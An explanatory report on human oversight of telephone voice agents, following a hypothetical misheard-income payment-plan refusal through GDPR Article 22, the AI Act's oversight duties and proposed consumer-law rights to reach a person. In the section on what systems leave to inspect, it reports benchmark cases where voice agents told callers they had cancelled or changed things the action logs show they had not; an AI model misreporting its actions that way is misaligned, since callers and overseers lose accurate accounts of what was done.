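# Human oversight in automated voice services: when and how a person should be able to intervene

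## How an automated voice service reaches a decision, and where a person can step in

An automated voice service is a telephone line on which software, called a voice agent, talks with callers and works out what they want. The agent can answer a question, route the call, refuse a request or carry it out. Banks use voice agents for card services, clinics for intake and reminders, and energy suppliers for meter readings and payments. Some of these calls end in a decision about the caller, and some of those decisions will be wrong. Whether a person can correct a wrong decision depends a good deal on when in the call it takes effect and what the software records.

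### From keypad menus to voice agents

Older automated lines play a recorded menu ("for billing, press two") and wait for the caller to press a key. The company wrote every branch in advance, and a key press is hard to misinterpret. Callers could end up in the wrong branch, but a log of the keys they pressed would show exactly how they got there. A voice agent lets callers skip the menu and say what they need in their own words, but it then has to interpret what they said.

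E.ON Next, a British energy supplier, replaced its keypad menu with a voice assistant for billing calls, according to McKinsey's *How utilities can rewire customer operations with agentic AI*. The company's chief commercial officer, Lennertz, writes in *Connecting the future* that the assistant now answers all residential calls and supports more than five million accounts. McKinsey credits the project with cutting inbound calls by about half. But McKinsey is a consultancy with an interest in such projects, and calls can fall either because customers got what they needed or because they gave up.

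Elsewhere the software does less. At the Czech supplier ČEZ Prodej, callers state their reason and the software connects them to the right member of staff, according to a company statement in ParlamentníListy.cz's *ČEZ*. A virtual assistant there completes only simple calls without staff, such as the more than 15,000 a year in which customers read out their meters. Mobile News reported in *Virgin Media O2 puts AI voice bot on broadband support calls* that in September 2026 the telecoms company was testing a voice agent on routine broadband faults, with staff still available to callers who needed more help.

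The research firm ContactBabel found that 19 per cent of contact-centre operations use voicebots and 45 per cent expect to by the end of 2027, according to Smart Customer Service's *Voice Self-Service Hasn't Improved in 20 Years*. Voice self-service still handles only 9 to 10 per cent of interactions, about the same share as two decades ago.

### One call, step by step

A hypothetical caller owes an energy supplier €640 and phones to ask for a payment plan of eight instalments of €80. The supplier grants a plan if each instalment is no more than 5 per cent of the caller's monthly income. This caller takes home €1,900 a month, so the limit is €95 and the supplier should grant the plan.

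1. **Speech recognition.** A turn detector judges that the caller has stopped speaking, and a recogniser turns the audio into text. The caller said "nineteen hundred". The text reads "nine hundred".
2. **Interpretation.** A language model takes the text together with its instructions and the conversation so far, and classes the call as a request for a payment plan.
3. **Identity check.** The agent asks for personal details and compares them with the account. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Bench*, set up a fictional bank whose agent must match the last four digits of a card, a name, and an address or phone number before it may read anything out.
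4. **Decision.** A fixed rule or a model settles the request. Here it is arithmetic: 5 per cent of €900 is €45, which is less than €80.
5. **Action.** The agent sends a command to the company's systems, which engineers call a tool call. Had the plan passed, the command would have created it. As things stand, it records a refusal.
6. **Spoken reply.** A speech synthesiser tells the caller that the supplier cannot offer the plan.

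Five of the six steps worked as designed.

Vendors already sell products that handle this kind of call. destinationCRM's *Teneo.ai Launches AI Agents for Utilities* lists negotiating payment plans for overdue accounts among one product's tasks. E.ON Next appears more cautious. Lennertz describes helping customers who struggle to pay as work for staff, and the software company Kraken says the supplier's voice bot handles meter readings and payments, while a separate system manages debt.

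Automated voice services can fail at reasoning as well as at speech recognition. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) ran voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI through 278 customer-service tasks with simulated English-speaking callers. A reasoning model working in text completed 85 per cent of the tasks. The voice agents completed 31 to 51 per cent with clear audio, and 26 to 38 per cent once the team added noise, accents and interruptions. In the 91 failed calls that the team examined by hand, the main obstacle was the identity check. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out, and could not continue with the task. Yet among the tasks that text models completed and most voice agents failed with clear audio, reasoning errors caused more of the failures (13 of 43) than transcription errors did (10).

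Those models date from the winter of 2025–26, and newer ones may do better. The later test by Meyer and colleagues used systems available in July 2026 and still found many errors. Its eleven voice agents took 3,300 simulated calls about bank cards and handled 63 per cent of them correctly, with the best at 71 per cent. Neither study measured how often these systems fail real customers, because both teams made some scenarios deliberately difficult. Meyer and colleagues also work for the company that runs the test platform.

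### What different systems leave for a person to inspect

The six steps above describe a cascade, in which separate models transcribe, reason and speak. A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio, with no text stage in between. In a hybrid, a model processes the caller's audio directly but sends its answer as text to a separate synthesiser.

In a cascade, someone trying to find out why the payment plan failed can open the transcript the decision was based on, find "nine hundred", and play the recording to hear what the caller said. A speech-to-speech system has no such text. In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) had to judge the output of such systems from a transcript made afterwards. That is weaker evidence, because a second recogniser run after the call may well write "nineteen hundred", correctly, and then the refusal looks inexplicable.

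The same caution applies to transcripts that a company makes for other purposes. E.ON's *happy people* describes a tool that transcribes customer calls and tags them by tone, topic and urgency. The tool helps staff find calls and study them in bulk, but its transcripts may not match what a voice agent acted on.

The log of tool calls is useful with either design, because it would hold the income figure that went into the rule. It also shows when an agent claims to have done something it didn't do, which a transcript alone can't show. One agent tested by Meyer and colleagues told a caller that it had cancelled a pending card replacement and ordered a new one, but the log held a single order and no cancellation. Ray and colleagues found an agent that announced a new shipping address without having changed anything. Meyer and colleagues counted at least 27 clear mismatches between speech and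 action among 1,290 failed checks. This is a small share, but they counted conservatively, and a single language model did the grading. A reviewer needs the recording, whatever text the agent worked from, and the log of actions, all with synchronized timestamps.

The two designs may differ less internally than the diagrams suggest. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one speech model, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like a matched cascade, as if it transcribed first and reasoned afterwards, while another, Qwen2-Audio, did not. The models it examined kept information about tone of voice but failed to use it. A supplier should therefore not assume that a speech-to-speech agent will respond to distress in a caller's voice just because it receives the audio. Cascades also persist for a practical reason, since *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026)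 found them the only workable choice for a company that wants to host a real-time agent entirely on its own machines.

### What is particular to speech

Had the supplier refused by letter, with "monthly income: €900" in the second line, the caller would probably have spotted the mistake at once. On the phone the reasons vanish as the agent speaks them, if it gives any. Callers cannot skim or reread, as Bogavelli and colleagues point out, and someone who hears a wrong confirmation code cannot tell from the context that it is wrong. Nor can callers scan a list of alternatives. Zolynski, Favro and Villata (2022), in *Voice Assistants and Other Conversational Agents*, made this point about home assistants, which tend to offer a single answer and so narrow the user's choice. A caller who hears "we cannot offer that plan" does not learn whether a ten-month plan would have passed. (It would not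 have, at €900. At the true income it was never needed.)

Transcription errors also pass into the decision without looking like errors. Speech recognition is usually measured by word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and inserted words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. If the recogniser gets one word wrong in a 300-word call, the rate is only 0.3 per cent, but that word can still lead to the wrong result. For this reason, Bogavelli and colleagues separately measured how often systems correctly transcribed key details such as names, dates and codes. Across their seven cascades, this accuracy correlated very closely with task completion (0.93). They call transcription only a candidate bottleneck, because the sample is small and the systems with better recognisers may also have better models. Some groups of speakers are affected by these errors more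 than others.

People will wait ten seconds for a web form to check an application, but on the phone a pause of a few seconds sounds like a dropped line, and callers start talking again. In Bogavelli and colleagues' test, the three most accurate cascades took more than five seconds on average to reply when they had to consult a company system. The quicker ones, at under 2.7 seconds, were less accurate. An agent can also reply too soon. In the noisier calls run by Ray and colleagues, xAI's agent cut in before the caller had finished in 84 per cent of turns. If a caller says "nineteen hundred, but that's before the rent", an agent that cuts in may miss the second half of the sentence.

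### Four kinds of output

The results of a call differ in how much harm a mistake does before anyone can correct it.

*Information*, such as a balance, a due date or an explanation of a bill, is the mildest. A wrong answer does harm only if the caller relies on it. *Routing* sends the caller to a queue, a department or another line. At ČEZ Prodej it mostly saves time, but a caller whom the software keeps sending back to the start has in effect been refused, though no one recorded it as a refusal.

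A *refusal or grant* settles what the caller asked for. In principle, a supplier can reverse a refusal at any time, but the arrears keep building up in the meantime. Refusals are also easy for a company to overlook, because they may leave only a note, whereas a granted plan creates a new entry in the accounts. Contact centres track containment, the share of calls that the system resolves without passing them to staff. Depending on how a company counts, this can include callers who hang up after being refused.

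The fourth kind is an *action that is hard to undo*, such as taking a payment, cancelling a bank card or cutting off a supply. Taking steps in a safe order can leave time to correct a mistake. The fictional bank's agent had to offer to freeze a lost card before replacing it. When a caller insisted on a replacement without the freeze, the agents handled the call correctly 1 time in 33.

### Where a person can step in

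People often use "human in the loop" for any involvement of staff, which hides the differences that matter to the caller. *Human contact* means being able to speak to a person, whether or not that person can change anything. *Human intervention* means that a person is involved in a particular case and can change its outcome. *Human oversight* is the wider arrangement that lets people monitor a system and correct, override or stop it. *Later review* means re-examining a case after the call has ended, and it counts as intervention only if the reviewer can change the result.

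| Moment | State of the payment-plan call | What a person can do | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | The agent has its 5 per cent rule and its permissions | Change the rule, or bar the agent from refusing plans | Oversight |
| Before the refusal | "Nine hundred" is in the system | Correct the figure, so that the plan goes through | Intervention |
| After the refusal, caller still on the line | The refusal stands | Reverse it, or merely explain it | Intervention, or contact only |
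| After the call | The debt keeps running | Reopen the case from the recording and the logs | Later review |

Oversight in fact runs through all four rows, since staff also watch calls as they happen and study them in bulk afterwards.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, puts most weight on the second row. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes the time before an output takes effect as critical for a person to act. It covers systems that follow fixed rules as well as those that use AI, so it includes the 5 per cent rule. On the phone that time is very short. Nine of the eleven agents tested by Meyer and colleagues had a median response time between 1.2 and 2.4 seconds, which is too short for anyone to read a transcript, notice the wrong income and correct it. Unless the agent stops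 and waits, a person's first realistic chance to step in comes after the caller has heard the refusal.

Whether the service stops and waits for a person depends on its design. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person who acts as a gate, without whom the process produces no decision, from one who acts as a switch and can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. A supervisor who may break into calls is a switch, while a member of staff who must approve each refusal is a gate, which means the caller has to hold or be rung back. The supplier could use different arrangements for different results, such as letting the agent grant plans alone but holding every refusal for approval. The caller with €1,900 a month would then wait a little longer for an answer, and the person approving the refusal would have to check the recording, because the refusal looks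 correct on the figures in front of them.

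## Decisions for which EU law requires human involvement

The energy supplier in the payment-plan example could let its voice agent refuse callers on its own or require staff to approve each refusal. EU law limits that choice for some decisions. The main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for certain uses of AI, and a directive on consumer credit covers loan applications. Each law applies under different conditions, so a call can fall under only one of them.

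### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union read this right as a prohibition. An organisation that takes such a decision without a permitted ground breaks the law even if the person never objects, which helps callers who don't know that software refused their request.

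Refusing the payment plan is clearly a *decision*. The Court reads the word broadly, and in *SCHUFA* applied it even to the calculation of a credit score. Calls that end without an answer are harder to classify. If the agent sends a caller back to the start three times and the caller hangs up, the caller has no plan, but the supplier can say that it never decided anything. The judgment does not settle whether this counts as a decision.

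The refusal was also *solely automated*, because a recogniser, a language model and a fixed rule produced it without any staff involvement in the case. A manager wrote the 5 per cent rule, but she decided nothing about this caller. Article 22 applies to automated processing of any kind, so the refusal is covered even though its last step was simple arithmetic rather than AI.

Suppose, though, that a supervisor was watching forty calls on a screen and could have intervened in this one. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a person whose contribution is necessary to the decision. On that reading, the refusal still falls under Article 22 because it took effect without her. If it had needed her approval to take effect, it would have fallen outside Article 22, provided that she considered the case rather than just clicking to approve it.

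The hardest part of the test is the effect on the caller. A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights, for instance by ending a contract or denying a benefit that the law grants. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 add criteria such as how long the effect lasts and whether it excludes the person from something.

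The supplier can argue that its refusal changed nothing, because the caller owed €640 both before and after the call and had no right to pay in instalments. This argument fails wherever national law obliges suppliers to offer a plan to customers in difficulty, because the refusal then denies the caller a legal right. Elsewhere, the outcome depends on the refusal's consequences. The debt is about a third of the caller's monthly take-home pay, while one instalment would have been about 4 per cent. If unpaid arrears can end in disconnection, a court would probably treat the refusal much like a refused credit application. If the supplier's debt team rings every refused caller the next morning, before any fee or deadline, the effect may be too small for EU law to require human involvement.

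Most calls to a voice agent fall well below this threshold. Reading out a balance, recording a meter reading or moving an appointment by a day affects the caller, but not as seriously as the GDPR's examples do.

### Permitted grounds and the caller's rights

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision with serious effects only if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent.

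The supplier would most likely argue that the automated decision is necessary for its contract with the customer. Under the 2018 guidelines, a company cannot use this ground if a less intrusive method would work just as well. A member of staff could check an income figure in a few minutes, and E.ON Next, as described earlier, appears to leave calls about payment difficulties to its staff. The supplier might answer that it receives far more requests than its staff can handle. Under the guidelines, volume can sometimes justify automation, as when an employer receives tens of thousands of job applications. It is unclear whether a few hundred payment-plan requests a day would be enough.

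Consent is a weaker justification over the phone. It must be explicit, so a recorded "by staying on the line you agree" is not enough, and it must be freely given. A caller in arrears who agrees because the only alternative is no payment plan has little choice, so the supplier would need to offer a route through staff that is not noticeably worse.

An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention from the organisation, express a point of view, and contest the decision. In the payment-plan call, a member of staff would have taken up the case, the caller could have said "nineteen hundred, not nine hundred", and the supplier would have had to reconsider the refusal. That exchange would have exposed the mistake.

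These safeguards apply only to decisions that already have a permitted ground. If the supplier has none, a person must make the decision before the agent tells the caller. Offering the caller a person afterwards, for example through a "press 0 to appeal" option, does not make the refusal lawful.

When a statute authorises automated decisions, the GDPR requires that statute to include suitable safeguards but does not specify which. This affects public bodies most. If a voice agent stops someone's housing benefit, that person may have to check national law to find out whether they have a right to human intervention and what it includes.

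A caller explaining missed payments might mention that the arrears built up during cancer treatment. The GDPR protects health data more strictly than most other personal data, and a solely automated decision may use it only with explicit consent or on the basis of a law that serves a substantial public interest. A web form can leave out questions about health, but a voice agent may receive this information without asking, so the supplier has to keep it from reaching the model that decides the request.

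### SCHUFA and the score that steers a colleague

Companies could easily avoid Article 22 if having any person at the end of the process were enough, and the *SCHUFA* case arose from that problem. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to banks and other companies. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA described its method only in general terms. It argued that it merely supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

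The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court was also worried that applicants would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe the applicant no explanation of the score, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

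Voice services can produce the same pattern. For example, the supplier's agent might ask its questions, calculate a "repayment risk" and pass the call to a member of staff, whose screen shows "82, high". She then tells the caller that no plan is possible. If staff refused 197 of the last 200 callers with a high score, they look very much like the banks in *SCHUFA*. That figure alone doesn't prove that staff simply followed the score, because the score may be good and they may have agreed with it after checking each case. A regulator would want to know whether staff could see the caller's income, and what happened in the three cases where they didn't refuse.

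The judgment dealt with a score that one organisation passed to another. If a credit agency produces the "82", the supplier's case is very similar, and the caller may also have rights against the agency. If the supplier calculates the score itself, the same reasoning is less certain to apply, because one company holds all the information and there is no gap in the caller's legal protection to close. But the caller could then argue that the colleague's part was a formality and that the refusal was solely automated in the ordinary sense. The supplier has to answer for the refusal in both cases.

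Involving a person can take a decision outside Article 22 without making it more accurate. In another version of the call, the agent passes on no score, only a note that reads "monthly income: €900". The colleague applies the 5 per cent rule herself, thinks about it, and refuses. Article 22 does not apply because a person made the decision without being steered by anything resembling a score, but the mistake is the same as before. The caller can still rely on the GDPR's general rules, which require accurate data and give people the right to have errors corrected, but someone has to notice the error first.

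### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and several other digital laws. It would rewrite the opening of Article 22 of the GDPR to state when an organisation may take solely automated decisions. The current text gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions, then lists exceptions. The change might make little practical difference, because the Court already reads the article as a prohibition with exceptions.

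A second, more significant change would allow an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. This would remove the strongest objection to the supplier's refusal, which is that staff could easily have checked the income. The caller would keep the right to human intervention after the refusal, but the supplier would no longer need to show why it had not involved a person earlier.

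Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that necessity would come to depend on how a company has designed its service, so automation could become lawful just because the business model relies on it. She works for EDRi, an association of digital-rights groups that campaigns against the package, but the payment-plan example supports her objection, because a supplier that had closed its debt team would be in a better legal position than one that still had staff to do the work.

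The member states seem to have dropped the proposed changes to the structure of Article 22 early. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that the changes appeared to be gone from a compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, the preamble of a later draft stated that people have the right not to be subject to automated processing except under certain conditions, which is close to the present law. A June working paper, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), did not include Article 22 in its list of the compromise's measures to simplify the GDPR.

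The Council adopted its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describe changes on research, data breaches and cookies, but mention none to Article 22. Because both are summaries, this omission is weak evidence that there were none, but it is consistent with the earlier drafts.

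Parliament appears to be heading the same way. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported in June that two of its committees had largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft. Parliament as a whole had not adopted a position by late October, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Once it does, it must negotiate the final wording with the Council and the Commission. As of December 2026, companies therefore still have to follow the existing Article 22, and it would be rash to design a voice service around the Commission's version.

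### What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

Article 22 of the GDPR applies based on a particular decision and its effect on a particular person, while the AI Act's high-risk duties depend on the system's purpose. If that purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, the duties apply to every call, including those that end well for the caller.

The Act divides the work between the *provider*, which develops a system or places it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. For a benefits hotline these might be a software company and a city council. Under Article 14 the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Some of the measures it builds into the product, and others it specifies for the deployer to carry out. They must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in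 *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reprint the article in full. It lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do. On a benefits hotline they could look like this:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it. The overseer knows that the recogniser confuses "nineteen" with "nine", and notices when refusals suddenly double.
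- Stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence speaks against it.
- Interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows "0.8", the overseer knows whether this is the chance that the caller qualifies or the recogniser's confidence in what it heard.
- Decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation or stop it with a button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state".

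The last item needs some thought when applied to phone calls. A factory machine is usually safe when it stands still, but a voice agent that stops mid-sentence leaves callers on a dead line. A safe state would have to include a destination for open calls.

The Act applies the whole list only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider may be able to argue that its product needs less. Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification. That rule does not cover a bank that uses a voiceprint only to check that callers are who they claim to be.

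Article 26 gives the deployer, here the city council, duties that the provider mostly can't carry out from a distance. The council must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. An override button is of little use to someone who isn't allowed to press it. The council must also make sure that any input data it controls suits the system's purpose. It has to monitor the system and, if it finds a serious risk, suspend it and alert the provider. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them or to help make them.

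### Which voice services are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses that matter for voice services, across eight areas such as education, employment and essential services. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for customer service. An agent that answers queries, changes orders and pays refunds must comply with the transparency rule and the GDPR, and it becomes high-risk if a company uses it in decisions on credit or insurance.

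| What the voice agent does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts emergency calls or sets priorities for ambulances, police or firefighters | Yes | Annex III names this use |
| Assesses who qualifies for essential public benefits, or grants, cuts or reclaims them | Yes | Annex III names it, where a public authority or someone acting for it uses the system |
| Scores a loan applicant | Yes | Annex III names creditworthiness checks, except for detecting fraud |
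| Assesses risk or sets prices for life or health insurance | Yes | Annex III names this use |
| Decides on a payment plan for energy arrears | Uncertain | It may or may not be a creditworthiness check |
| Takes meter readings, explains bills, reports broadband faults | No | None of the eight areas covers it |

Whether a voice agent is high-risk depends on what it does. An agent that books check-ups at a medical practice is not high-risk. If the same agent asks about chest pain and decides which callers need emergency care, it probably is, because Annex III also covers the triage of emergency patients. Software that infers callers' emotions from their voices falls under a separate high-risk category, whatever the call is about. An energy supplier's customer line is not high-risk just because the company sells energy, since Annex III covers electricity and gas only where AI serves as a safety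 component in supplying them.

The Act exempts systems in these areas from the high-risk class if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for someone else's assessment. An agent that takes down a benefit claimant's name and address and puts the call in the right queue might qualify. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, that is, uses personal data to evaluate things such as their finances, health or reliability.

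The payment plan is a borderline case. The supplier compares the caller's income with the instalments to see whether the caller can afford them, which in everyday language is a creditworthiness check. The Act's preamble supports that reading, since it says credit scoring is high-risk because it affects access to money and essential services, including electricity. However, the supplier is collecting an existing debt rather than lending money, and a fixed rule written by people is not AI as the Act defines it. The AI in this call only processed the caller's speech and filled in a number, which could count as a narrow procedural task even though the error occurred at that step.

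That argument would be much weaker if the supplier replaced the 5 per cent rule with a model that uses callers' past behaviour to predict who will pay. Such a model profiles callers, so the exemption would no longer be available, and the dispute would depend on whether a payment plan counts as credit. The supplier could therefore take on new duties through an upgrade that its engineers might consider small.

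In ordinary service calls, the only duty in the Act that a caller will notice is in Article 50(1). It requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people are told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably attentive person. On the phone, they must be told at the start of the conversation. As synthetic voices improve, fewer companies will be able to claim that it was obvious. Article 50 does not give callers a right to speak to a human.

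The duties also start on different dates. The disclosure duty has applied since 2 August 2026, the start date that the law firm Philip Lee gave for the Act's transparency obligations. The duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III were due to start on the same day, and those for AI in regulated products a year later, but the EU postponed both in June 2026 through a separate law that dealt only with AI. Gardhouse and colleagues give the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses, which include the benefits hotline and the emergency line, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 also exempts many systems already in use until their design changes significantly, and gives systems meant for public authorities until August 2030 to comply. As of December 2026, no supplier or city council is yet in breach of Article 14 or 26.

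### Loans and automated credit checks

People who apply for a loan have a newer and in some ways stronger right under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225). Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and those national laws had to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender's creditworthiness check *involves* automated processing of personal data, the applicant can demand human intervention. This includes a clear explanation of the check, a chance for applicants to give their view, and a review of the assessment and the loan decision. A lender that rejects an application must also tell the applicant that it used automated processing and how to contest the result.

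The word "involves" avoids most of the difficulties with Article 22. Applicants don't have to prove that the decision had a significant effect or that it was solely automated, so a lender can't get around the right by having an employee sign off the result. If a bank's voice agent takes down an applicant's income for an automated check, the bank therefore has to offer the applicant access to a person, even if a loan officer makes the final decision.

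This probably doesn't cover the payment plan, because the directive leaves out agreements to postpone payment of an existing debt free of charge. Eight instalments of €80 come to exactly €640, so the supplier would charge nothing for the delay. If it added interest or a fee, that exclusion would no longer apply, and the supplier would have to check whether it was now offering consumer credit. If it was, the caller would have a stronger right to human involvement than under the free plan.

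### Whether Article 14 can protect better than Article 22

Researchers disagree about how much the AI Act's oversight rules will achieve. In their favour, Article 14 still applies when a benefits officer considers a system's recommendation and decides for herself, although Article 22 no longer does. Article 14 mentions automation bias, particularly for systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers. It also takes effect before anything has gone wrong and does not depend on callers knowing their rights. Had it covered the colleague who read "monthly income: €900" on her screen, the system would have had to enable her to understand that the recogniser gets numbers wrong.

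Baum and Laux add that the two articles call for different kinds of involvement. The usual reading of Article 22 calls for what they term a gate, while Article 14 calls for an overseer who acts as a switch. They argue that the law requires this overseer to be prepared and able to intervene, not just to be in the right position. They also show the limits of correcting a system from outside. Someone who reviews a week of calls, or sets the agent's limits in advance, only changes how it handles later callers. To change the result for the current caller, an overseer has to step in before the decision takes effect, which she can rarely do on the phone unless the service waits for her.

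Article 14 also gives callers no right they can invoke. It places duties on the provider, and the authorities enforce them. People affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask the deployer for an explanation, but the Act does not give them a right to obtain human intervention, as the GDPR does. If the overseer misses a wrong refusal, the caller therefore cannot use the Act to have a person review it.

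It may also be hard to tell whether oversight works. Langer and colleagues compare two ways of testing it. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that there is a stop button and that staff have been trained on automation bias. This costs little, but a hotline could pass while its overseers miss most of the errors. The alternative is to observe overseers at work for a set time and record whether they notice faulty outputs and correct them properly. The city council might plant 50 wrong refusals among a week's calls and count how many its staff catch. Such tests need expertise and money, and their results may not apply to another service or hold after the next software update. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two by running an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. Those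 standards were still in draft in early 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues, who also found no official guidance specifically on AI agents.

More fundamentally, Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people. A company buys a voice agent so that nobody has to listen to the calls, but Article 14 requires it to make sure that someone can do so effectively. The objection is strong for a hotline with thousands of simultaneous calls, but weaker if the agent handles the routine cases and stops at those that could harm someone.

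Article 22 is currently the better protection for the caller with €1,900 a month, though an uncertain one. It already applies, it does not depend on whether a payment plan counts as credit, and it lets the caller demand that a person look at the case. It is less specific than Article 14 about what that person must be able to see and do. The supplier could give its staff the abilities described in Article 14 without waiting for a court to decide which class its voice agent belongs to.

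## Laws that give callers a right to reach a person

Consumer law is beginning to give customers a right to human contact that doesn't depend on whether software made a decision or how serious the effects were. Article 22 of the GDPR does depend on these conditions, so it may help a caller whose payment plan a voice agent refused, but not one who wants to tell somebody that their broadband has failed for the third time this month. The EU has adopted a right to human contact for financial services and is considering one for consumers generally. Spain and California have gone further and set answer times.

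### The gap in EU consumer law

In 2024 the European Commission completed a "Fitness Check" of whether three consumer directives still worked in digital markets. It found them necessary but incomplete. According to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*, one gap is that consumers have no right that applies across all sectors to demand human contact when dealing with a company's chatbot.

According to Inside Privacy, the Consumer Rights Directive and the e-Commerce Directive mean that a company cannot offer a chatbot as its only contact channel and must also give customers traditional ones, such as a postal address and a telephone number. That protected people well enough when a telephone number meant a person would answer. But an energy supplier that uses a voice agent to answer every call still has a telephone channel, so a customer who gives up on the website's chatbot and calls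 instead may reach another automated system.

Some sectors have stricter rules. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Digital Services Act bars online intermediaries from relying solely on automated tools for direct communication with their users. Loan applicants, as described earlier, can demand human intervention if a credit check involves automated processing, but neither this rule nor the one in the Digital Services Act covers a call about a broadband fault.

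In its response to the Commission's call for evidence, the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) argued that no new law was needed because existing law already guarantees human oversight wherever automation is involved. This is true of loans and of refusals serious enough to fall under Article 22. But most calls fall below that threshold, and for those it is hard to name a provision that would entitle the customer to reach a person. The Commission seems to have agreed, since its July 2025 consultation listed the use of chatbots for customer service among the problems with digital contracts (Lewis Silkin, *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act*, 2025).

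### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

The Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The draft regulation would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and add new duties for companies that deal with consumers. Article 25 covers customer service and, according to techUK's *The Digital Fairness Act*, would require traders to let consumers communicate with a human on request and "when other means are not effective". Companies could still use chatbots. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, a person would have to be available to existing customers who cannot solve their problem.

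A customer would therefore have to ask for a person, and could do so only after another form of service had failed. Customers and suppliers are likely to disagree about whether it had. In the payment-plan call, the agent listened, checked the rule and gave a clear answer in a few minutes. The supplier could say that its customer service had been effective and that the caller merely disliked the result. The caller would say that the agent misheard the income and that talking to it further wouldn't help. Both accounts are plausible, and if the supplier's own software decides which is right, it will probably log the call as resolved. It would be simpler to treat a customer's request for a person as sufficient evidence that the automated service isn't working for that customer. Companies would object that some people ask for a person before trying the agent.

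#### Does it cover telephone voice agents?

Published accounts of Article 25 leave open whether it covers telephone lines. TLT's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a duty that arises where online customer service is not working. Read literally, that covers the chat window on a supplier's website but not the phone number printed on its bills. techUK quotes the phrase "other means", which is not limited to online service.

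Other parts of the proposal can support either reading. Its general rules apply to commercial practices online and offline. Its ban on manipulative design covers online interfaces "whether auditory or visual", according to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), so the drafters evidently considered interfaces that speak. But that ban is also limited to online interfaces, and an ordinary phone call isn't obviously one, even if the software that answers it runs in a data centre. On the narrow reading, a supplier would have to let a customer reach a person after a failed chat but not after a failed call, even when the same language model handled both. There is no good reason for that difference, and Parliament and the Council could remove it by naming telephone services in the text.

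#### Who would have to comply, and who would enforce it

The duty would bind nearly every business that sells to consumers in the EU, including businesses based elsewhere. TLT mentions one exclusion, for investment services, which have their own legislation. Small firms are not exempt, so a hairdresser who lets a voice agent take bookings would need to be available when the agent couldn't handle a call, which might mean returning calls between appointments.

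The proposal also omits public bodies, which is more serious. It deals with commercial practices, so it would not help someone trying to get past the voice agent on a council's benefits hotline. That person depends on Article 22 if the decision is serious enough, and otherwise on national administrative law. People claiming benefits seem to need the protection more than broadband customers, who can at least change provider.

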